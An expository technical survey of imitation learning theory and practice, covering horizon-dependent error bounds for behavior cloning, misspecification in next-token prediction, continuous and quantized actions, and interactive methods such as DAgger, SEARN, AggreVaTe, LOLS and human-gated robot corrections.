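Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin at a fork. The left branch has no penalty, and the right branch has a penalty of 1 at each of the $H$ steps. In $n$ demonstrations, the recorded share of right turns is typically off by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If a learner copies this share, its expected total penalty is off by about $0.5H/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations. This error averages to zero over possible datasets, which is how Rajaraman and colleagues could prove a faster average rate for problems with few states. But an engineer has only one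 dataset, and Foster and colleagues construct problems in which every algorithm's penalty exceeds the expert's by an amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ with probability at least 1/8.

Many random choices matter much less than this one. If an expert passes obstacles on the left or right at random and both sides are about equally good, each choice has little effect on the total cost. When no single action can change the expected total cost by more than a constant, $\sigma^2$ and the number of demonstrations needed grow only in proportion to $H$.

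### What an interactive expert can't fix

Researchers developed interactive methods, in which the expert labels states the learner visits, partly to escape the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues prove that for realizable problems these methods can't beat behavior cloning with log loss across all policy classes.

A simplified version of their example has two towns. A car spends each run in one town, and that town is the second with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs available for learning. In the first town, the expert always turns left. In the second, the expert either always turns left or always turns right, and the learner isn't told which. A wrong turn adds 1 to the loss and has no later effect, so recovery is as easy as possible ($u = 1$).

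With probability about 37%, none of the $n$ runs starts in the second town. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds $H$ to the excess in any later run that starts there. The expected excess is about $0.37 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac1n \times H \approx 0.18H/n$. Access to the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't get to the second town to ask. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either.

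Interaction can still help in particular problems. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a good second action makes up for a poor first one. Cloning has to learn the complicated first action, while an interactive learner can get it wrong and learn the correction from a few runs. In another example, a learner can identify the expert almost at once by deliberately visiting a state that the expert never visits. Cloning can't use this state, and neither can DAgger, which is interactive but doesn't explore deliberately. These examples, which Foster and colleagues call somewhat contrived, show that the value of interaction may have little to do with the length of the task.

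### Experiments with longer tasks

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues recorded runs from an expert network and trained a new network to imitate it, using the same architecture so that the learner could represent the expert. They scaled the rewards to keep the range of the total reward the same at every horizon, so the theory predicts no effect of horizon as long as the expert doesn't become more complicated.

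| Task | Horizons | Shortfall from the expert as the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker | 50 to 500 | About the same |
| Beamrider, an Atari game | 50 to 300 | Slightly smaller |
| Car, steering around obstacles to a goal | 10 to 40 | Slightly larger |
| Dyck, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order | 10 to 40 | Clearly larger |

The improvement in Beamrider may come from the extra data in longer runs, since a run of 300 steps contains six times as many examples as a run of 50. The Dyck result may not be a counterexample, because longer bracket sequences need a more complicated expert, and hence a larger policy class. As a rough measure of complexity, the researchers multiplied together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose with the horizon in Dyck, and much less in Car. That fits their explanation,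 but four horizons in two tasks are too few to establish it.

In the Walker2d experiment, validation loss on the expert's states tracked the reward that the learner earned when it acted by itself during one training run with log loss. With squared error, validation loss predicted reward less reliably, and some versions of the network had similar validation losses but quite different rewards.

### When the class doesn't contain the expert

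Foster and colleagues acknowledge that realizability matters. If the best policy in the class still has an error rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ on the expert's states, cloning with an error-counting loss can have an excess cost of order $RH\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, however many demonstrations it gets. With one-step costs, this is the quadratic bound again. Log loss avoids the extra factor of $H$ if some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence over whole runs, but that divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any action the expert might take.

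Language models are an important case, since next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with log loss and no model can represent all the text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse the learned model can be than the best one in its class. They look for the smallest factor $K$ such that

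$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi^*}) \le K\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P_\pi,P_{\pi^*}) + \text{an error that vanishes as } n \to \infty.$$

For log loss, $K$ grows at least in proportion to $H$, and it can be infinite if some models assign almost no probability to text that occurs.

Suppose, for example, that each prompt has one correct continuation of $H$ tokens (pieces of text), and the class contains only two models. Model F is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.01. Model G is perfect on the rare prompts, but on the common ones it gives the correct first token a probability of 0.1. F gets about 1% of texts wrong and G gets 89% wrong. F's expected log loss is $0.01 \times H\ln 100 = 0.046H$, and G's is $0.99 \times \ln 10 = 2.28$. Minimising log loss therefore selects F for texts of up to 49 tokens and G for anything longer. This happens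 because F's log loss on the rare prompts grows with every token, even though a failed text counts as one failure whatever its length.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $K$ is at most of order $H\log W/\delta$ when no correct token is more than $W$ times as likely under the expert as under a model in the class. They remove the dependence on $\delta$ by training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test. Adding a little of the expert's probability to the learner's inside the loss removes the dependence on $W$, but not the factor of $H$. This requires access to the expert's probabilities, which are available when, for example, a large model trains a smaller one. For a deterministic expert and one-step costs, putting $K \propto H$ into the bound $4R\,D_H^2$ gives an excess of order $H^2$ times the best model's squared distance from the expert.

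The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps $K$ constant by comparing models in pairs with a bounded score, so that one strange text can't outweigh many ordinary ones. In the example, it chooses F at any length. However, it must solve a minimisation and a maximisation at once, over products of $H$ probability ratios, which makes it impractical for large models.

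Two further results suggest that no easy substitute exists. First, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that sums a separate loss for each step, $K$ is at least of order $H$ for some class with separate policies at each step. The result also covers some interactive methods, including Forward, an early method that trains the policies one step at a time. A weakness of the proof is that the best policy in its example is only $2^{-H}$ away from the expert, so even $H$ times that distance is negligible. Second, they show that for a simple family of language models, no fast algorithm can make $K$ grow more slowly than every power of $H$, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. This does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. With only two kinds of token, learning blocks of $k$ tokens jointly reduces the factor to $H/k$, but the computation grows very quickly with $k$.

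In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in simulated walking. Their experts saw the full state of the simulation, while the learners saw only the last three observations and so couldn't always tell what the expert would do. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps on three tasks and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. As the horizon grew, behaviour cloning fell further behind the expert, and so did DAgger, but to a lesser extent. Foster and colleagues had found that the gap stayed flat on similar tasks. Song and colleagues contrast the two results and suggest that misspecification, not a shortage of data, may be the main reason that cloning errors compound.

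That is plausible, but the two studies being compared also used different tasks and experts. Song and colleagues trained with squared error instead of log loss too, though this probably doesn't explain the difference, because squared error did about as well as log loss in the earlier Walker2d experiment. A controlled test would vary only whether the learner sees the full state or the restricted view.

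The gap between the class and the expert can also widen with the horizon $H$. In a model that Song and colleagues analyse, each observation is misleading with probability $\delta$. If the true state changes completely at random at every step, earlier observations don't help correct a misleading one. The total variation distance between the expert's runs and even the best learner's is then at least of order $\delta H$, until it approaches its maximum.

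### A separate policy for every step

The bound $R\log|\Pi|/n$ depends on the horizon $H$ through $R$, and $\log|\Pi|$ may depend on it too. With 50 states and 2 actions, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies whose action depends only on the state, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 35. If the learner can use a different policy at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{5000}$ possibilities and $\log|\Pi|$ is about 3,466. Ignoring constants and taking $R = 100$, keeping the excess cost below 1 requires about 3,500 demonstrations in the first case and 350,000 in the second. Doubling the horizon doubles the first number and quadruples the second, in line with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues.

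An interactive expert does reduce the dependence on horizon when each step has a separate policy. Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of DAgger then has an excess of order $u\log|\Pi|/n$, up to logarithmic factors, with the recoverability $u$ in place of $R$. If the expert can take over after any mistake and keep the excess to at most 2, the bound for a 100-step task is fifty times smaller. With one shared policy, their bound for DAgger is $uH\log|\Pi|/n$, which is no better than cloning unless $u$ is below 1.

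Nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, so the favourable case is the usual one. But sharing parameters across steps, as the Dyck learners also did, doesn't guarantee that the problem stays equally hard as it gets longer.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range. Suppose the expert's steering angle varies smoothly with the car's position. After $n$ demonstrations, a learner can typically get within about $1/n$ of the expert's angle, but it will almost never match it exactly. If any difference counts as an error, the learner errs at every step, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and both the quadratic bound and the Hellinger bound become useless.

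Walker2d strictly falls outside the theorem because the expert always took the mean of its action distribution, and a learner that samples actions from a Gaussian matches that exact value with probability zero. The good results on Walker2d show that cloning can work with continuous actions, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

A more sensible measure is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that small distances on the expert's states can turn into exponentially larger costs when the learner acts by itself. This happens even in systems that seem forgiving. Their stability condition compares two runs of the same system with different starting states and actions, and requires that

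$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\| \le B\lambda^{t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t}B\lambda^{t-k}\,\|a_k-a'_k\|$$

for constants $B \ge 1$ and $0 < \lambda < 1$. Any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an error of 0.1 in one action moves the next state by at most 0.1, the one after by at most 0.05, and so on. The condition must hold both when nobody is controlling the system and when the expert is, with $a_k$ and $a'_k$ then standing for disturbances added to the expert's actions. The expert and the dynamics are also deterministic and smooth, which means that their outputs change at a limited rate and without sharp bends.

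The theorem applies to learners that are about as simple as the expert. The learner's average action must be a smooth function of the current state, and any random noise must have the same distribution in every state. Let $e_n$ be the error, on the expert's states, that a good algorithm can achieve with $n$ demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which any algorithm that returns a simple policy has, on at least one problem, an expected excess cost of at least a constant times

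$$\min\{1.05^H e_n,\ \text{a cap that doesn't depend on } H\}.$$

The factor $1.05^H$ is 132 at 100 steps and 17,293 at 200. It overtakes $H^2$ at about 222 steps. In a version of the problem where $e_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting 100 extra steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

Errors can grow even in a system where disturbances fade, because the learner's own reactions can make it unstable. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number that should stay at zero, and it follows either $s' = 0.9s + a$ or $s' = -0.9s + a$. Both versions return to zero if left alone. The expert for the first version plays $a = -0.9s$ and the expert for the second plays $a = 0.9s$, which brings each expert's own system back to zero in one step. But if the first expert's policy controls the second system, the state is multiplied by $-1.8$ at every step, and an error of 0.001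 grows to 0.36 in ten steps.

One recorded correction would tell these two systems apart. In the problems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, the demonstrations don't contain enough information to do so. Always playing zero would be safe in either system, but it wouldn't match the expert's actions on the demonstrated states. A simple learner that matches them makes one of the two systems unstable. An engineer who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. The excess cost of those policies is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon.

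The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. According to other results in the paper, no type of policy avoids exponential growth in the worst case if the system is unstable when left alone, but plain cloning works well if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states. A learner can also avoid exponential growth in the theorem's construction if its policy isn't smooth, its noise depends on the state, or it commits to several actions at a time (action chunking).

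When the researchers simulated one of their hard systems, behavior cloning with a squared-error loss did badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and action chunking improved it further. But over long runs, all the learned policies did worse than always choosing the zero action, because the system settles down by itself. Since the researchers designed this system to be difficult, the results don't show how often real robots behave this way.

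### Rounding actions to a finite set

Many recent robot controllers use the same kind of network as language models, which needs a finite set of tokens, so their developers round each action to one of a fixed list of values. This rounding, called quantization, makes an exact match possible again, so training with log loss can learn the rounded expert at a rate of $\log|\Pi|/n$. But the robot then carries out rounded actions, which the expert never did, and more demonstrations don't reduce the rounding error.

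Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon under two conditions. The first is a form of stability. If two runs have the same random events and their actions stay close, their states must also stay close, except with small probability. Unlike the condition of Simchowitz and colleagues, this one allows random dynamics and needs to hold only for small differences in actions.

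The second condition is that nearby states must lead to nearly the same probabilities over rounded actions. Cao and Xie show that errors can still grow exponentially if the learner and the expert both satisfy only the weaker requirement that the action itself changes gradually with the state. Such a learner responds to a small shift in state with a small shift in action, which shifts the next state, and so on. If the probabilities change only slightly, the learner will most likely choose the same rounded action it would have chosen without the shift, so the shift in state does not carry over into the action.

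A simplified calculation shows why the growth is then polynomial. Assume that the learner has copied the rounded expert perfectly, that rounding changes an action by at most $\varepsilon_q$, and that disturbances fade as in the stability formula above. While the expert and learner choose the same rounded actions, their states stay within $r = B\varepsilon_q/(1-\lambda)$ of each other. Let $\kappa(r)$ be the largest probability that a shift of $r$ in the state changes the chosen action. The probability that they ever choose different rounded actions is at most $H\kappa(r)$, and the extra cost after that is at most $H$, so this adds at most $H^2\kappa(r)$ to the expected cost. The small differences before that point add a term proportional to $H(r + \varepsilon_q)$. With $\kappa(r) = 0.0002$ and 100 steps, the probability of choosing different rounded actions is at most 2%, which adds at most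 2 to the expected cost.

The rounding method also matters. Dividing each action dimension into equal bins limits the rounding error for every possible action. Some developers instead train a network to choose the list of values, which can make the average error on the expert's data very small. Cao and Xie show that such a quantizer can still violate the smoothness condition and lead to a large excess cost, so a low rounding error on the expert's data can be as misleading as a low prediction error there. They also propose using a learned model of the dynamics, which removes the smoothness requirement and improves the dependence on the horizon.

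The table shows how the excess cost grows when one-step costs lie between 0 and 1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance over whole runs between the expert and the best policy in the class. In the first four rows, the class contains the expert.

| Setting | Further assumptions | Growth of the excess cost with $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, log loss | One policy for all steps, $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ fixed | $H/n$ (or $1/n$ if the total cost is at most 1) |
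| Deterministic expert, log loss | A separate policy for each step | $H^2/n$ |
| Deterministic expert, DAgger with log loss | A separate policy for each step, recoverability $u$ | $uH/n$ |
| Stochastic expert, log loss | One policy for all steps, $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ fixed | $H/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sqrt{H/n} + H/n$ if no single action matters much |
| Class lacks the deterministic expert, log loss | Unlimited data, limited probability ratios | Up to $H^2D^2$ |
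| Class lacks the deterministic expert, ρ-estimator | Unlimited data and computing power | Up to $HD^2$ |
| Continuous actions, simple learner | Stable but unknown dynamics, smooth expert | At least $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's states in the worst case, up to a cap |
| Rounded actions, log loss | Stable dynamics, smooth action probabilities | Polynomial in $H$ times a term that shrinks with the rounding error, plus the error from limited data |

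## Training on the learner's own states

An engineer can fill the gaps in a cloned learner's data by running the learner and asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Retraining then changes which states it reaches, but training the steps in order is one way to avoid this problem.

### One policy per step

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, trains a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 trains on the expert's actions in the task's starting states. The engineer runs this policy for one step, the expert labels the resulting states with the actions it would take, and the policy for step 2 trains on those labels. Running the two policies in order then gives the states for step 3, and so on.

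The policy for step $t$ starts training after all the earlier policies are final, so its training states follow exactly the distribution it will encounter in use. The bound $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the recoverability of the task, can therefore use the average training error $\varepsilon$ directly. In the road-and-ditch example, 1% of the training states for the step 2 policy are in the ditch, so the policy learns to climb out.

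This method requires a separate policy for each of the $H$ steps, so a trip of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 policies. The engineer can't stop training early, because the remaining steps would have no policy.

### Handing over gradually

Daumé III, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, use one policy for all steps and hand control from the expert to the learner a little at a time. Their algorithm, SEARN, starts from an expert that reads the right answers off the training labels. In each round it runs the current policy $\pi$ on every training example and stops at each state along the way. There it tries every available action, lets $\pi$ finish, and records how much worse the outcome is than with the best action. A classifier $\hat\pi$ learns from these costs, and the next policy is a mixture:

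$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\hat\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\pi.$$

At every step, the mixture follows $\hat\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. When the expert's probability is close to zero, SEARN removes the expert and rescales the other policies' probabilities.

Each round can make the policy only slightly worse. If $\varepsilon$ is the average extra cost of the classifier's choices and $c_{\max}$ the most a run can cost, then for $\alpha < 1/H$

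$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J(\pi) + \alpha H\varepsilon + \tfrac12\alpha^2H^2c_{\max}.$$

This follows from splitting runs by how often they use the new classifier. If a run never uses it, the cost is the same as before. A run uses it exactly once with probability at most $\alpha H$, and that use adds $\varepsilon$ on average, because the training costs were measured with one new decision and $\pi$ making all the others. A run uses it more than once with probability at most $\frac12\alpha^2H^2$, and the proof then uses the worst-case cost. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration rests on the same argument, but its mixture moves towards a good policy instead of away from one.

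With $\alpha = 1/H^3$ and $2H^3\ln H$ rounds, the final policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $2H\varepsilon\ln H + (1+\ln H)\,c_{\max}/H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average over rounds. For $H = 100$ steps, $\alpha$ is one in a million and training takes about 9.2 million rounds. Daumé III and colleagues consider these values far too pessimistic because a new classifier usually agrees with the old policy. In practice, they choose $\alpha$ by testing on separate data.

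SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), the other method from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, mixes policies in a similar way but learns from the expert's actions instead of costs. In round $n$ it trains a policy $\hat\pi_n$ on states from the current mixture and moves a probability of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ from the expert to $\hat\pi_n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expert's share is 12% after 20 rounds, and SMILe then drops the expert.

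The weakness is that the finished controller follows the first policy more often than any other, even though that policy trained only on the expert's states and is therefore an ordinary cloned policy. After the remaining policies' shares are rescaled, the first has 11% and the twentieth only 1.5%.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to produce a single policy without random mixing. The expert performs the task first, and the learner clones it. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state the learner visited with the action the expert would take there. The engineer adds these labels to the earlier data and retrains the learner on all of it. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

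Suppose the learner in the 100-step road-and-ditch example has a 0.01 probability per step of slipping off the road that it can't avoid. Training determines only whether it stays in the ditch, as learner A does, or climbs out, as learner B does.

| Round | Who drives | Expected road and ditch states per run | Policy after retraining | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Expert | 100 and 0 | A (tied with B) | 37.2 |
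| 1 | Learner A | 63.4 and 36.6 | B | 1.97 |
| 2 | Learner B | 99.0 and 1.0 | B | 1.97 |

A and B tie on the expert's states, and the table shows the case where training happens to return A. In round 1 the expert labels every ditch state "climb out". With one run from each driver, A is expected to disagree with the labels 38.2 times and B 1.6 times, so training returns B. Training returns B again in round 2. A single run might not be enough, because in 37% of runs A doesn't slip early enough to produce any ditch states. With five runs per round, the chance of getting no ditch states falls to 0.7%.

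In round 1, DAgger requires letting A drive, and A spends more than a third of the run in the ditch. This is harmless in a game but not on a road. The expert also has to label 100 states per run, including ones it would never have reached. A planning program can do this easily, but a human has to say how they would steer while the car is doing something else, without feedback from the car on whether that steering would have worked.

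Ross and colleagues partly address the safety problem by letting the expert make each decision in round $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, and reducing $\beta_i$ over time. The early runs then go less badly, but their states no longer come from the learner's policy alone.

### Why some policy in the sequence must do well

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, where a learner repeatedly commits to a choice and only then finds out how good it was. In round $i$ the choice is a policy $\hat\pi_i$, and the loss function is the average disagreement with the expert on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ visits:

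$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Every policy $\pi$ has a loss in round $i$, but on $\hat\pi_i$'s states. Only $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is a policy's error on its own states. A no-regret algorithm is one that guarantees

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N,$$

where the average regret $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The guarantee holds for any sequence of loss functions, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing the learner's choice. It therefore also holds when the learner's own policies determine the losses.

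The rest takes one line. The smallest of $N$ numbers can't exceed their average, so

$$\min_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)] \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

At least one policy in the sequence has an error of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own states. If $\ell$ is at least 1 whenever this policy would act differently from the expert, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uH(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$.

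The regret $\gamma_N$ arises because each policy is chosen before the states it will visit are known. In the example, A's error on its own states in round 1 is 0.372, while B would have had an error of 0.006 on the same states. B drives in all the later rounds and adds no further regret, so the average over $N$ rounds is $0.366/N$. Retraining on all past data is an online algorithm called follow-the-leader. If the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. About $uH$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are then enough to reduce the regret's contribution to the total cost to a constant.

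More rounds don't remove $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on the pooled states. In the example it is about 0.0099, because no policy in the class avoids slipping. After 100 rounds the guarantee is a cost of at most $200 \times (0.0099 + 0.0037) = 2.7$, while B's true cost is 1.97. When the policy class is too limited, $\varepsilon_N$ can be much larger than the best error on the expert's states. This limited the performance of Laskey and colleagues' simulated robot, which had to fit one linear rule to two regions.

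Letting the expert make some decisions adds a third term to the bound. The expert acts at least once in a run of round $i$ with probability at most $H\beta_i$, so the total variation distance between the states in the data and the learner's own states is at most $H\beta_i$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most $\min(1, H\beta_i)$ to the bound for that round. When $H = 100$ and $\beta_i$ starts at 1 and halves each round, these additions sum to 8.6, an average of 0.086 per round over 100 rounds.

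These results assume exact averages. With $m$ runs in each of $N$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1, sampling error adds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(mN)}$ to the bound, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. Keeping this term below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 runs in total, though Ross and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to show that far fewer are enough. The theorem also doesn't identify the good policy, which may not be the last one. An engineer has to test the candidates on their own runs, or pick one at random and accept the average loss.

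### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The original experiments compared DAgger with cloning and with the mixing methods. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart using a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floated in space, so a bad turn could send the kart over the edge. Each method got one lap of data per round, about 1,000 images, for 20 rounds. Cloning didn't improve with more laps because the laps all looked much alike. With SMILe, a mixing method, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

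In Super Mario Bros., the score was the distance Mario covered on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of Mario standing right next to one. DAgger's runs did contain such examples, and it learned to get free. It scored higher than SMILe and every version of SEARN that the researchers tried.

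DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert played only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of decisions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the first version collected too many nearly identical states when Mario got stuck, while occasional expert actions freed him and made the data more varied. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

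The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter to help predict the next. A learner that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters correct. Training with the true previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own predictions, reached 85.5%. SEARN did about as well even with $\alpha = 1$, which replaces the whole policy every round and made learning unstable in Mario. Changing the policy hardly changes the states in this task, because only a small part of the input depends on earlier predictions.

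### Experts that see more than the learner

The Mario expert was a planner that read the game's internal state and simulated the future exactly, while the learner received only image features and its own recent actions. This arrangement is common in robotics because such experts are easy to obtain in a simulator. But the expert may choose different actions in two situations that look the same to the learner, and the learner can't distinguish them however many labels it gets.

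Song and colleagues studied when training on the learner's own states matters, using simulated walking robots whose learners saw only a few recent observations. Without motor noise, DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning with the same limited observations. Behavior cloning did about as well as DAgger only on the easier tasks. When the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger, and the gap generally grew with the noise. Giving the learner more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

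Their explanation is that under exact dynamics, each observation narrows down the current state, so the learner can soon work out most of what the expert sees. Under noisy dynamics, the state keeps changing in ways that earlier observations can't reveal, so the ambiguity returns at every step.

They also found that it partly helps to train the expert with more motor noise than the task has. Such an expert tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the learner confuses them. This improved the learner substantially on one task and modestly on another, even though the expert was no longer the best for the actual task. The extra noise didn't help when the actual task had none.

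Expert labels can mislead a learner that knows less than the expert. Suppose one of two bridges is out, at random, and only the expert knows which. Taking the wrong bridge adds a penalty of 100, and a detour that avoids both adds 10. The expert always takes the sound bridge, so half the labels are "left" and half are "right". The learner doesn't learn to take the detour because no label is "detour", so it picks a bridge and incurs an average penalty of 50.

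### Costs instead of labels

AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, would find the detour. It runs the learner up to a random step, tries some action there, and lets the expert finish. It records the state, the action and the remaining cost. The learner then trains on all the records so far to choose actions with low expected cost. In the bridge example, the average costs are 50 for left, 50 for right and 10 for the detour.

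Costs also help the learner make better compromises when it can't avoid every mistake. If the expert takes over afterward, slipping off the road adds 2 to the total cost, and failing to climb out of the ditch adds 1. DAgger treats these mistakes as equally bad, while AggreVaTe gives the slip twice the weight.

Its guarantee has the same structure as DAgger's. Apart from a term for any mixing with the expert, which shrinks as the rounds go on,

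$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}} + \varepsilon_{\text{regret}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average excess cost that any one policy achieves on the pooled states, compared with taking the best action in each state. The factor $u$ no longer appears because the data now include the cost of each mistake.

Costs take many more runs to collect than labels, however. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe the cost of only one action in one state. Comparing several actions from the same state means returning to it each time. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, simple implementations of such methods need a reset and an expert demonstration at every time step. This is rarely practical outside a simulator.

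AggreVaTe also assumes that the expert will finish the run, so it can lead a learner onto a narrow road that only the expert can drive. The same assumption makes it undervalue information. For example, suppose a sign before the bridges shows which one is out, and stopping to read it adds 1 to the total. If the expert takes over afterwards, the total is 1 after reading the sign and 0 after driving past it. The learner therefore never reads the sign and takes the detour, for a total of 10 instead of 1.

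LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), from Chang and colleagues, changes who finishes. The learner does the roll-in, and at each step the algorithm tries every action. A reference policy finishes the run with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. The learner updates after each training example, and the final policy $\bar\pi$ picks one of the learned policies at random and follows it throughout. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the total cost of $\bar\pi$ exceeds the reference's, and $G_t$ the most that $\bar\pi$ could save on average by following another policy in its class at step $t$ only. The algorithm guarantees that

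$$\beta\,\Delta + (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{H} G_t \le H\delta_N,$$

where $\delta_N$ is the average excess cost in training. With a good reference, a small $\delta_N$ keeps both parts small. With a bad one, $\Delta$ can be negative, which leaves room for large missed savings, but then the learner has already beaten the reference.

Even with unlimited data and policies, $\delta_N$ may not reach zero, because the best action when the reference takes over afterward may not be the best one when the learner does. Chang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time can need on the order of $2^H$ updates to reach a policy that no single change would improve.

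In practice, LOLS performed well even with poor references. On sentence parsing, it attached 90.5%, 90.2% and 89.4% of words correctly with an optimal, a mediocre and a bad reference, while SEARN scored 84.0%, 81.1% and 63.4%. The paper reports that LOLS significantly outperformed SEARN on all tasks, but in its tagging results SEARN scored higher, with 94.88% against 94.13%.

### Human corrections on robots

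A robot in a kitchen can't safely run a poor policy to the end, and a person can't easily label joint movements from a recording. Robotics researchers therefore often use human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a version for folding clothes. An operator watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state, and guides it back to a valid one. Researchers add the recorded corrections to the training data. Operators step in less often as the policy improves, so the takeover rate also helps researchers judge whether another round is worthwhile.

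This makes labelling natural and limits the damage, but DAgger's proof assumes a label for every state the learner visits, and that no longer holds. Mistakes the operator doesn't notice go uncorrected. Takeovers also change which states come next. If an operator climbs out of the ditch every time learner A slips, a run contains about one ditch state instead of 36.6. If the operator always takes over just before the car leaves the road, the run contains no ditch states, and the learner is never taught to climb out.

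*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) still reports good results. It compared corrections with extra demonstrations on eight tasks, two of them in simulation, using three types of robot. The figures below are success rates without human help.

| Training data | Sorting strawberries (simulated) | Fridge and radio (simulated) | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 53.2% | 39.6% | 25.6% |
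| Plus 100 demonstrations | 55.6% | 30.4% | 58.3% |
| Plus corrections from 100 runs, in one batch | 89.2% | 80.0% | not tested |
| Plus corrections from 100 runs, in four rounds | 92.8% | 90.0% | 93.9% |
| Four rounds, also training on the robot's own actions | 10.8% | 88.0% | not tested |

Extra demonstrations didn't help on the fridge task. The evidence for corrections is stronger than the evidence for repeated rounds, because a single batch collected with the original policy gave most of the improvement in both simulated tasks. Repeated rounds added 10 points on the fridge task, but the single-batch result there varied by about 15 points between evaluation seeds.

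Equal numbers of runs can also take different amounts of work. Operators spent 72% less time per run controlling the robot in the fourth round than in the first, but they had to watch it throughout, and Ai and colleagues didn't measure the time spent watching.

The last row of the table is a warning about which data to keep. DAgger trains on the learner's states with the *expert's* actions. Recording the robot's own actions as if they were correct can teach it to repeat its mistakes. Yet *Pixel-UMI* (2026) found that keeping complete corrected runs worked better than keeping only the corrections. Average progress on folding a box and hanging a jacket started at 7%. Over two rounds, it rose to 51% and then 80% with complete runs, compared with 47% and then 70% with corrections only. The initial policy had learned from human demonstrations, so complete runs may have helped by adding examples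 of the robot doing the easy parts.

A few corrections can improve a policy substantially. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten corrected runs raised the success rate at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 63%. Fine-tuning did slightly better at stacking Jenga blocks (90% against 86%), a difference of about one attempt in 30.

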